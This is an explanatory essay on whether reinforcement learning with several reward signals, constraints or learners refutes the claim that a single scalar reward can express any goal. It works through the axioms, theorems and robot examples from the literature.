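# Reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and whether it refutes the claim that one reward is enough

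## The claim that one reward is enough, and what would count against it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number that measures how well it is doing. The program is called the agent, the number is called the reward, and everything the agent acts on is called the environment. In the textbook form, the agent receives one reward after each step. Many working systems instead have several rewards, several learners, or several kinds of sensor. Some researchers see such systems as evidence against a well-known claim in the field, that any goal can be represented as the pursuit of a single number. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the claim is and on which of these features a system has.

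### The basic model

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a hospital. Its battery is either full or low, and at each step it either delivers a parcel or charges. Charging earns nothing and fills the battery. A delivery on a full battery earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low. A delivery on a low battery succeeds half the time, also earning 1 and leaving the battery low. Otherwise, the robot stops in a corridor and somebody has to carry it to the charger, which results in a reward of −3 and a full battery.

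This is a complete Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of a task. It has states (full, low), actions (deliver, charge), probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "deliver when full, charge when low". The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

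G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the cautious policy and γ = 0.9, the value of a full battery is 1 plus 0.9 times the value of a low one, and the value of a low battery is 0.9 times the value of a full one. Solving these equations gives about 5.26 for a full battery and 4.74 for a low one. The corresponding values for the policy "always deliver" are −2.41 and −3.79, so the cautious policy is better from either state. A learning agent isn't given the probabilities needed for these calculations, so it has to estimate the values, or improve the policy directly,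 from experience.

### Two hypotheses and three claims

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, it holds that having any goal or purpose can be understood as trying to make the expected total of some scalar signal as large as possible. A scalar is a single number, and in the parcel robot example this expected total is the expected return. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) compares the hypothesis's role to that of the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption about what a machine can compute that underlies computer science. Researchers often assume the reward hypothesis without arguing for it.

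David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis in 2021. It holds that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can all be seen as ways for an agent to get as much reward as possible from its environment. The abilities they list include knowledge, perception, imitation, language, social intelligence and general intelligence. Their statement of the hypothesis doesn't specify that reward is a single number, but Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that Silver and colleagues' paper defines reward as a scalar and states that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

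People who argue about these hypotheses often treat three claims as one. The expressibility claim, which is Sutton's, is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising some scalar reward. The abilities claim, from the 2021 paper, is that an agent that maximises one scalar reward in a rich enough environment can acquire every ability that we count as intelligence. The design claim is that people who build agents should prefer methods that maximise one scalar reward. Silver and his co-authors come close to making the design claim when they argue that solutions to special cases, such as learning with several objectives, do not usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar reward is itself the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

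The expressibility claim lends some support to the abilities claim. Bowling and colleagues cite John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right, and if every goal can be expressed as maximising a reward, then anyone who solves reinforcement learning has solved artificial intelligence. This argument would fail if some goal could not be expressed as a reward, but the abilities claim could still be true, because it requires only some suitable reward, not a reward for every goal.

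Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this, and Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, give the instruction "always go in the same direction" as an example. Suppose the parcel robot passes two junctions on every trip, and its owner accepts left at both or right at both, but never one of each. A Markov reward for one turn cannot depend on the other. The two mixed trips consist of the same four turns as the two accepted trips, so the two pairs have the same combined reward. If both accepted trips get the maximum reward, both mixed trips must get it too.

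The robot could still learn to see, plan or talk in pursuit of some other reward. "Reward is enough" describes an agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggests that it might need to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. The two junctions are no reason to doubt this, though one may doubt it on other grounds. Precup and Singh evidently saw no contradiction, since they co-wrote both this paper and "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" in 2021. The expressivity paper leaves to future work whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

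Critics can also attack the abilities claim without appealing to multiple rewards. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that shaping an agent's behaviour is hard in practice because tight constraints leave human rules driving most of what the agent does, while loose ones may let its behaviour turn destructive or unpredictable. This objection applies equally to an agent with several rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept the abilities claim for learning and imitation but dispute it for social intelligence and the fuller uses of language. They also oppose the design claim because they consider it unsafe to build general intelligence with one scalar reward, even if it is possible.

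### Sensors, rewards and learners

A system with twenty sensors is no more of a challenge to the expressibility claim than a system with one. If the parcel robot is given a camera, a microphone and a laser scanner, its observation, the data it receives at each step, grows longer, but its reward stays the same. Sensors rarely reveal the whole state. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, and each place may call for a different action. Researchers model this as a partially observed MDP, which still has one reward function. The true state is hidden, and the agent estimates it from what it has observed and done.

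A sensor reading can also be used to calculate reward. If the robot uses its microphone only to decide where to go, the reading is an observation, but it becomes part of a reward if the designer has the learning algorithm keep the noise down. It then matters whether the designer adds the reading to the existing reward as a term or makes it a separate reward.

Now suppose the hospital counts both the parcels delivered and the minutes the robot blocks a corridor. When the reward function returns both numbers at each step, the model is a multi-objective MDP. Each policy then has two returns instead of one, and a policy that delivers more but blocks more is neither better nor worse than one that delivers less and blocks less until somebody specifies a trade-off. The hospital could instead ask for as many parcels as possible with no more than twenty blocked minutes a day on average. That is a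 constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one reward while the others must meet set thresholds.

Two robots that are both rewarded for the hospital's total parcel count face a team problem, which researchers call a decentralised partially observed MDP (Dec-POMDP) when each robot sees only its own sensor data. They have one number to maximise, but it is hard to work out which robot deserves credit for it, and hard for each to act well without knowing what the other knows. Two robots from rival firms, each rewarded only for its own deliveries, are playing a stochastic game. Each maximises a scalar, but the pair may not maximise any single number. Analysts instead look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no robot can gain by changing only its own policy. Sutton's hypothesis concerns the goals of an agent, so this case does not contradict it and is relevant only if someone ascribes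 a goal to the group.

Whether a system counts as one agent or several is partly a modelling choice. One machine can contain several learners, each with its own reward. It may then look like a single agent from outside, even though the learners inside it are playing a game with each other.

### Three questions to ask of a case

Several rewards reduce to one when the designer fixes the trade-off between them before training. Suppose the designer decides that five blocked minutes cancel out one parcel. The agent then maximises a weighted sum of two expected returns. Because expectations add, this is the same as maximising the expected return of a single reward, the weighted sum of the two. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states the general result that, with fixed weights wⱼ on rewards rⱼ, the task is ordinary reinforcement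 learning with the reward Σ wⱼrⱼ.

Weights that change are less clear-cut. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that if the weights change with circumstances, those circumstances can be counted as part of the state. A robot that gives parcels less weight when its battery is low still has one reward function, since the battery level is already in the state. In other systems, the weights are chosen after training. *LEMUR* (2026) describes methods that feed the weights to a single policy network as an additional input, so that one network covers many trade-offs. An animal has no designer to choose its weights, and Bowling and colleagues accordingly treat an agent's own goals separately from a designer's goals for it.

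Systems also differ in when they combine their signals. A system can combine them into one reward before the learner receives anything. It can combine them in the value estimate, using a separate critic to predict the return from each reward and then adding up the predictions. It can also use each reward to compute a separate correction to the policy, then merge the corrections. Or it can keep whole policies separate and use another rule to choose between the actions they propose. Some systems never combine the signals and instead produce a set of policies for a person to choose from.

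For any one policy and fixed weights, the weighted sum of the separate values equals the value of the weighted reward, so combining the rewards late is not in itself evidence for anything. The order matters when the rule is not a weighted sum. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods by whether they combine the rewards before or after taking the expectation. Suppose the hospital has two floors and scores a policy by whichever floor gets fewer parcels. The first policy tosses a coin each morning to choose a floor and takes ten parcels there. The second takes four parcels to each floor every day. If the hospital applies its rule to each day and then averages, the first policy scores 0 and the second scores 4. If it averages first, each floor gets five parcels a day under the first policy, which then scores 5, while the second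 still scores 4. Either order can be reasonable, depending on whether parcels can wait.

A case is a counterexample to the expressibility claim if no single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Bowling and colleagues adopt this reading of the hypothesis and prove that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences behind the goal obey five axioms. Other readings are possible. Abel and Herrmann list three things that "task" can mean: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events.

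Requiring only that the reward make the right policy optimal is too weak a test because, as Abel and Herrmann note, every policy is optimal under a reward that is always zero. Requiring the reward to be Markov also keeps the claim from being too easy to satisfy. Without that requirement, one could take a utility for every possible history and reward the agent at each step by whatever that step added to the utility. Bowling and colleagues observe that this always works for preferences that satisfy the classical axioms of rational choice. But the agent, or whoever rewards it, may then have to remember the whole history. In practice a little memory often suffices. If the state records the first turn, an ordinary Markov reward can express the rule about the two junctions. If it records the day's deliveries to each floor, a reward at the end of the day can express the day-by-day form of the hospital's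 rule.

In the other form, where the hospital averages first, no scalar reward ranks all policies as the hospital does, even if the reward depends on the whole history of deliveries. A robot could toss a coin once, on the first morning, and serve the winning floor from then on. Before the toss, the expected number of parcels is five a day for each floor, so this robot scores 5. A robot that always serves the upper floor scores 0, as does one that always serves the lower. From the first delivery on, the coin-tossing robot behaves exactly like one of those two, with equal probability, so its expected return is the average of theirs. An average cannot be higher than both numbers, so no scalar reward can rank this robot above both of the others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes the same point about constrained goals. Having many drives does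 not defeat the reward hypothesis, since a fixed function can merge them into one number, but a constraint may defeat it. Sometimes only a policy that acts at random, such as foraging half the time, satisfies a constraint best, whereas every scalar reward has at least one optimal policy that involves no chance.

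## When several rewards can be replaced by one

Bowling and colleagues use five axioms to settle whether a goal has a Markov reward. The axioms are conditions on preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of an agent's observations and actions. Which history occurs often depends on chance, so the preferences must also cover lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of each of two histories. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onwards, whoever holds the goal prefers the lottery it produces to the other policy's.

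### The five axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first four axioms in the 1940s as conditions of rational choice under uncertainty. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone offered an apple or a banana, for example, cannot decline to compare them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.

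Independence requires a preference between two outcomes to hold when each is mixed with the same third outcome at the same odds. In Bowling and colleagues' example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Ordinary people break this axiom. A parent with one sweet and two equally deserving children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet outright to either child, but independence makes the toss exactly as good as either gift.

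Suppose somebody would rather have an ice cream than stay at home without one, and would rather stay at home than die in a car crash. If they have to drive to the shop for the ice cream, continuity requires that for some chance of a fatal crash, the trip is exactly as good as staying at home. Anyone who drives to a shop for a treat accepts a small risk of such a crash.

Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Let t be a step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed before every history in it. There must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, the same for every A and B, that makes a person indifferent between these two lotteries:

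- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

This expresses, in terms of choices alone, that putting t first multiplies the strength of the preference for A over B by γ(t). If t is a bus ride and γ(t) = 1, a person who faces even odds of a film and a concert does not mind whether the ride comes before the film or before the concert. The factor γ(t) can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so no value of γ(t) suits somebody who always wants a different dish at dinner from the one at lunch, preferring meat after fish and fish after meat.

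Preferences that obey all five axioms have a utility u and a reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history that begins with step t is the reward for t plus the discounted utility of everything that follows. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first four axioms yield a utility whose expected value ranks all lotteries. Let the empty history have utility zero, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. The fifth axiom, applied to h and the empty history, then implies that the utility of t·h minus the utility of t equals γ(t) times the utility of h, which rearranges to the formula. For a parcel robot that delivers, charges and delivers again, with γ = 0.9 at every step, the formula gives 1 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.81.

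The discount factor can differ from step to step. It is 0 at a step after which nothing counts, such as the end of a game, and 1 where delay does not matter. The preferences determine both the discount factor and the reward, except for the reward's scale. Conversely, any ranking that follows the formula obeys the axioms. The current version of the paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

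In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed the simpler condition that putting the same step before two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, this condition is equivalent to their fifth axiom with γ(t) allowed to exceed 1.

### Why only a weighted sum will do

Nothing in the axioms limits the number of rewards that a designer starts with. Ten rewards are no obstacle as long as the rule for combining them leads to preferences of the right kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out which rules do. In their setting each policy has k expected returns, J₁ to Jₖ, all with the same discount factor, and a rule ranks the policies by these returns. Their Theorem 1 states that if any scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking as the rule, then so does a weighted sum,

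R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

where s is the state and a the action. A designer who has established that no weights work can therefore stop looking for a cleverer formula.

The proof uses a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The return from any Markov reward is linear in these counts, because it is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action. If some scalar reward reproduces the rule's ranking, then two policies with the same k returns, which tie under the rule, must also have the same scalar return. The scalar return therefore cannot change unless at least one of the k returns changes. Since all these returns are linear in the counts, the scalar return must be a weighted sum of the k returns, up to a constant that does not affect the ranking.

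A lexicographic rule, which uses the second reward only to break ties on the first, fails this test. Suppose the hospital ranks policies by their expected number of collisions, and compares parcels delivered only when two policies are equally safe. A weighted sum has to give each collision a fixed weight, say 1,000 parcels. If one policy delivers one more parcel than another but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, it gains 1 and loses 0.1, so it ranks higher under the sum but lower under the rule. A larger weight does not help, because policies that act partly at random can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. For any weight, some pair of policies will differ so little in risk that the difference in parcels decides the sum. One of the pair may be a wasteful policy that drives down the same corridors with an empty basket, but the ranking has to cover every policy.

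This rule breaks the continuity axiom, since no number of parcels makes up for any extra risk. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that obey completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity can still be represented by a utility, in the form of a list of numbers compared entry by entry, starting with the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this theorem to sequences of steps. It also shows that two numbers are enough when one outcome is infinitely bad and continuity holds among all the others. The agent then has to track only its probability of staying safe and its expected reward. Such a rule is so demanding that the robot must never move if standing still is the only way to rule out a collision.

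A worst-case rule, which judges a policy by its lowest return, cannot in general be replaced by a single reward, for the same reason that no single reward worked in the example of the hospital's two floors. Skalse and Abate note an exception when the same reward gives the lowest return under every policy. The rule then depends only on that reward, so that reward can replace the full set.

Suppose the hospital asks only whether the robot delivers at least eight parcels a day on average. A policy that delivers nine and one that delivers twelve are then equally good. By Theorem 1, an equivalent scalar reward would be the parcel reward times some weight. Only a weight of zero makes these two policies tie, but it also makes them tie with a policy that delivers seven, which misses the target. The threshold also violates independence. Policies that deliver seven and three are equally bad, but mixing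 each evenly with the policy that delivers twelve gives averages of 9.5 and 7.5, and only the first meets the target. Constrained MDPs can't be reduced to a single reward either, except in degenerate cases.

Theorem 1 has a forerunner in welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group whose members each rank lotteries by expected utility. He assumed that the group does too and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version replaces the members with the separate rewards and the group with the scalar reward. Their theorem still needs its own proof, because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every lottery over them. A task can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

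Critics can resist both theorems by rejecting their shared assumption that a group should rank lotteries by expected utility. The parent who tosses a coin for the sweet does not accept this assumption, and neither does a hospital that wants to be fair to both floors.

### What it means to express a task

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the hospital needs only one good policy, so it is unreasonable to demand a ranking of all of them. Skalse and Abate themselves show that any stationary (unchanging over time) and deterministic (involving no chance) policy is optimal under some scalar reward. The reward is 0 for the action that the policy chooses in each state and −1 for every other action. The reply is especially strong for the collision rule. A finite task has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty for collisions ranks all of these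 correctly, and the top-ranked policy is also the best by the hospital's own rule.

The recipe with 0 and −1 has little practical use, however, because writing down the reward requires already knowing the policy. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour leaves an agent with nothing to work out. Skalse and Abate give another reason to care about the whole ranking. Learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies they do find. The recipe also does not cover policies that rely on chance. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are equally good, playing rock every time is just as good.

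*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes an intermediate test, in which the designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The strict version requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be worse. The looser version requires only that each acceptable policy be better than each unacceptable one. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot accepts any trip through two junctions except one with a right turn at both. A reward of −1 for each right turn passes the looser test, since the acceptable trips earn 0, −1 and −1 and the unacceptable one earns −2. No Markov reward passes the strict test, because if a single right turn at either junction leaves the total reward unchanged, right turns at both also leave it unchanged.

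*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also describes an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or establishes that there is none. The paper tests it on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward under the strict test, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These proportions are a poor guide to how often real goals lack a suitable reward, because the sets were random and not goals that anybody holds. When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can learn well from it. On a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that moves went astray 35% of the time, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of two cautious policies from a reward designed for them.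 With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

The paper's proof that some tasks have no Markov reward relies on two kinds of counterexample. The first involves a place that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot never enters the basement, but its owner will accept only a robot that would turn left there. No reward can distinguish a robot that would turn left from one that would turn right, because they make identical trips. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is a preference about what happens, so two policies that lead to the same histories are equally good. This excludes the case before any axiom applies. Their answer seems right, even though an owner might reasonably care what the robot would do in a fire. If a fire has any chance of breaking out, some histories contain one, and a reward can account for it.

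In the second counterexample, the agent must choose different actions in two states. This requirement has the same structure as the rule that both turns must be the same. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. As with lunch and dinner, the better second choice depends on the first.

A reward that expresses a task in one building may also fail in another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Somebody with a complete map of a building can write a reward that penalises every state with no way back to the start. No ordinary reward does this in every building, because the instruction concerns what the robot could do, not only what it does. Using several ordinary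 rewards does not remove this limit, because they do not take the map into account either.

### Adding memory

When only the fifth axiom fails, the history-dependent reward described earlier is still available. In symbols, it is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h is the history before step t. When one adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility.

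A history-dependent reward can take much more memory than a Markov reward. If each step has ten possible combinations of observation and action, a Markov reward consists of ten numbers, but a history-dependent one may need a separate number for each of the 10²⁰ histories of length 20. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives this growth in the number of histories as a reason to doubt that agents can learn from such rewards in general. But many goals need far less memory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) cites work from 2025 on agents whose state includes a "stock", a running record of the reward so far. This one extra number lets an agent aim to keep a return within a certain range.

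Adding memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. The parent with the sweet violates independence even though they remember everything. A hospital that puts safety before any number of parcels violates continuity, no matter how much its robot records.

### Adding rewards

The other way to go beyond a scalar Markov reward is to keep several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a threshold for each reward and accepts a policy if its returns meet all of them. Suppose the robot alternates between two junctions forever, and its owner wants it to turn right at exactly one of them. With Miura's numbers, a left turn earns 0 on both rewards, a right turn earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second, the thresholds are 2 and −8, and γ = 0.9. Always turning left gives returns of 0 and 0, which miss the first threshold, and always turning right gives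 10 and −10, which miss the second. Turning right at only one junction gives about 5.3 and −5.3 or 4.7 and −4.7, depending on the junction, so both of these policies pass.

The second reward in this example is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information about the robot. Together, the two thresholds require a moderate number of right turns. No scalar reward for turning right or left can set this requirement, because maximising the reward makes the robot turn right as often or as rarely as possible.

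Miura proves that rewards with thresholds can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable policy has counts of states and actions that are an average of the acceptable policies' counts. This never takes more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. Deterministic policies always meet the condition, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical counts, as in the case of the basement. The method can fail for policies that involve chance. If the hospital accepts a robot that always serves the upper floor and one that always serves the lower, but rejects one that tosses a coin to choose between the floors, no set of thresholds can rule out only the coin-tosser. Its returns are averages of the other two robots' returns, so it passes every threshold that they both pass.

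Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They call one at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. A rule's expressiveness depends a lot on whether it combines the rewards before or after averaging over possible runs.

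When an objective combines several rewards within each run, one reward and a freely chosen function of its return can express the same objective. If the single reward is chosen so that no two runs have the same return, the return identifies the run, and the function can give that run any score. This replacement is possible in principle but offers little to a designer, because the function may be so erratic that no algorithm could learn from it.

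If the rule combines the averages, several rewards can express more than a single reward can. They can produce any ranking of policies based on a score that depends only on how often a policy makes each transition (a combination of state, action and next state). But being able to produce all such rankings requires a separate reward for every transition. The parcel robot, with two battery levels and two actions, would need eight rewards, and a robot with 1,000 states and ten actions would need ten million.

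Even a list of rewards cannot rank two policies differently if they differ only in states that neither visits. Assigning each policy an arbitrary score can rank them differently, but a single score per policy cannot reproduce every lexicographic ranking that a list of returns can express. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general, and advise choosing a method to suit the task.

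### Values that resist comparison

In these comparisons, Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, consider only complete rules, which rank each policy as better than, worse than or equally as good as any other. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question whether all goals allow such a ranking. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

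Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will choose one if its pay rises slightly, but a person who cannot compare them may remain just as torn. A scalar reward can represent only the first person's preferences. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to recognise what they rule out when they write down a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up the reward hypothesis.

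The robot has to do something, but what it does need not reveal how its designer ranks the options. Somebody who picks one of two jobs because the deadline has arrived has not judged that job to be at least as good as the other. Similarly, the designer has to fix the robot's behaviour, but the reward that does so may rank options that the designer never ranked.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue that completeness fails for living things because evolution produces organisms that no single scale can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. But the axiom concerns one agent's preferences, and being unable to rank a grasshopper against grass doesn't show that the grasshopper's own preferences are incomplete. They also argue that survival gives no complete ranking because it is a minimum standard, not a quantity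 to maximise. But a minimum standard does rank every pair of outcomes, since those that meet it are all equally good and all better than those that do not. If the goal is to maximise the chance of surviving, a reward of 1 for survival expresses it. Their case against independence is stronger, because it rests on constrained goals, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

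## Constraints on separate rewards, with the case of a patrolling robot

Suppose a robot guards a site with three places in a row: a gate, a charging station and a store. From the station, it must go to the gate or the store. At either end, it can stay or return to the station. Its owner requires it to spend at least a third of its time at the gate and at least a third at the store, and otherwise wants it at the station as much as possible. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues use an abstract version of this task to show that constraints can set a goal that no weighted sum of rewards can.

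### A patrol that needs a coin

The task is a constrained MDP with three rewards, one for each place. Each reward is 1 when the robot is at the corresponding place and 0 otherwise. The owner's two requirements leave at most a third of the time for the station, and a robot can reach this maximum by flipping a fair coin at every step. At the station, the coin decides whether the robot goes to the gate or the store, and at either of those places it decides whether the robot stays or returns to the station. In the long run, this robot spends a third of its time at each place.

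A robot that uses neither randomness nor memory cannot meet the requirements, because it always turns the same way at the station and so neglects one end forever. Every scalar reward for these places and actions has an optimal policy that uses neither randomness nor memory, so no such reward makes only the satisfactory policies optimal.

The same problem appears when we work through the possible weights. Suppose time at the station has a weight of 1, and the gate and the store can have any weights. If both are below 1, the best robot spends half its time at the station and the other half at whichever end has the larger weight. If the larger weight is above 1, the best robot stands at that end forever. The coin-flipping robot is optimal only when all three weights are equal, but then a robot earns 1 at every step wherever it is, so standing at the gate all night is equally good.

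These equal weights are nevertheless the correct Lagrange multipliers for the task. For each constraint, the standard method adds to the objective the multiplier times the amount by which the policy exceeds the threshold. With both multipliers at 1, every policy scores 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is the share of time the robot spends at the station under the best policy. The score therefore gives the best policy's value, but it can't identify that policy because all policies score the same.

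### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Csaba Szepesvári calls the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy" in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The post gives an even smaller example, with two states. In its simplest version, only one step counts. An agent starts in the left state with probability 0.8 and in the right state otherwise. In the left state, it can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the objective and −1 on the constraint reward. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The average constraint reward must be at least 0.

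If the agent stays on the left with probability p, its average constraint reward is 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.75. The objective averages 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p), which falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0.75.

| Probability of staying on the left | Objective | Constraint reward | Sum with a multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

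With a multiplier of 1, moving earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. With a smaller multiplier, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. With a larger one, it never moves and gets only half of the achievable objective. The best policy also depends on the starting probabilities, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state. For example, if the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should stay there only a third of the time.

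Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move equally often, every strategy breaks even, but only doing the same leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained task must still be the best when the multiplier can change in response to it.

A designer may not want a policy that relies on chance. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars, where random choices make it harder to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. But banning chance can make it very hard to find any policy that meets the constraints. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves its base, and two constraints fix its discounted return at exactly the value for leaving once every N steps. On a site with N places, a robot that uses neither chance nor memory can meet these constraints only by a round trip that visits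 every place once. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether such a trip exists. When chance is allowed and all rewards share one discount factor, linear programming solves the constrained task efficiently.

### Which axioms a constraint breaks

The earlier axioms explain why weights fail here. Suppose each outcome is a pair, with the objective first and the constraint reward second, and the average constraint reward must be at least 0. Let X = (2, −1), Y = (1, 0) and Z = (0, 1). Y is preferred to X because X breaks the constraint. An even mix of X and Z averages (1, 0), and an even mix of Y and Z averages (0.5, 0.5). Both mixes meet the constraint, and the first has the higher objective, so mixing in Z reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

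Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained tasks can also violate continuity. Of the same three outcomes, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, so continuity requires some mix of Y and X to be exactly as good as Z. No such mix exists, because any amount of X breaks the constraint and makes the mix worse than Z, while Y alone is better than Z.

Memory can't repair either violation, but it can help the robot behave well. A robot that remembers its last few moves doesn't need to toss a coin to decide where to go. It can repeat the route station, gate, gate, station, store, store, which gives each place a third of the time. A designer could reward each step of this route, but would have to work out the route first. The replies to the patrol example therefore look for a general way to use memory.

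### Multipliers that keep moving

One reply is to let the multipliers change while the robot works. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues divide time into short stretches and update the multiplier for each end after every stretch:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(share of the stretch spent there − 1/3))

In their simulation, the step size η is 0.5. A stretch away from the gate raises the gate's multiplier by about 0.17, and a stretch spent entirely at the gate lowers it by about 0.33. While the gate's multiplier is below 1, the robot leaves the gate whenever it is there. When that multiplier is above 1 and is the larger of the two multipliers, the robot stays. Neither behaviour is acceptable on its own, but by switching between them the robot spent a third of its time at the gate on average.

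Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided that some policy exceeds every threshold by some margin. The long-run averages then meet the thresholds with probability 1, and the objective falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. As long as the multiplier for a place stays above 0, it records how far the robot has fallen behind on the time it must spend there, so it serves as the robot's memory.

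The theorem applies to a robot whose multipliers keep changing. If somebody stops updating them and keeps the current policy, the robot may stand at the gate forever. Relearning the policy after each change also takes time. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues adjusted the policy gradually, as common methods do, the gate's multiplier passed 1 at about round 382,000 of training, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000.

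They avoid this delay by adding the multipliers to the state. The robot first learns what to do for many fixed values of the multipliers, and the update rule then adjusts the multipliers while the robot works. In a larger simulation, an agent on a square field had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

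This robot does not quite maximise one scalar reward on a larger state, because the multipliers stay fixed within each task during training and the robot never learns to plan for how its behaviour changes them. The designer's update rule accounts for that effect instead.

Szepesvári suggests obtaining a single policy that one can keep by changing the multipliers much faster than the policy, so that each policy update uses multipliers that have already adjusted to the current policy. In a one-state example, this made the policy settle at the right mixture. The policy kept swinging between extremes when the speeds were reversed, as they were in nearly all the papers on the subject that used two speeds. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the proposed version works.

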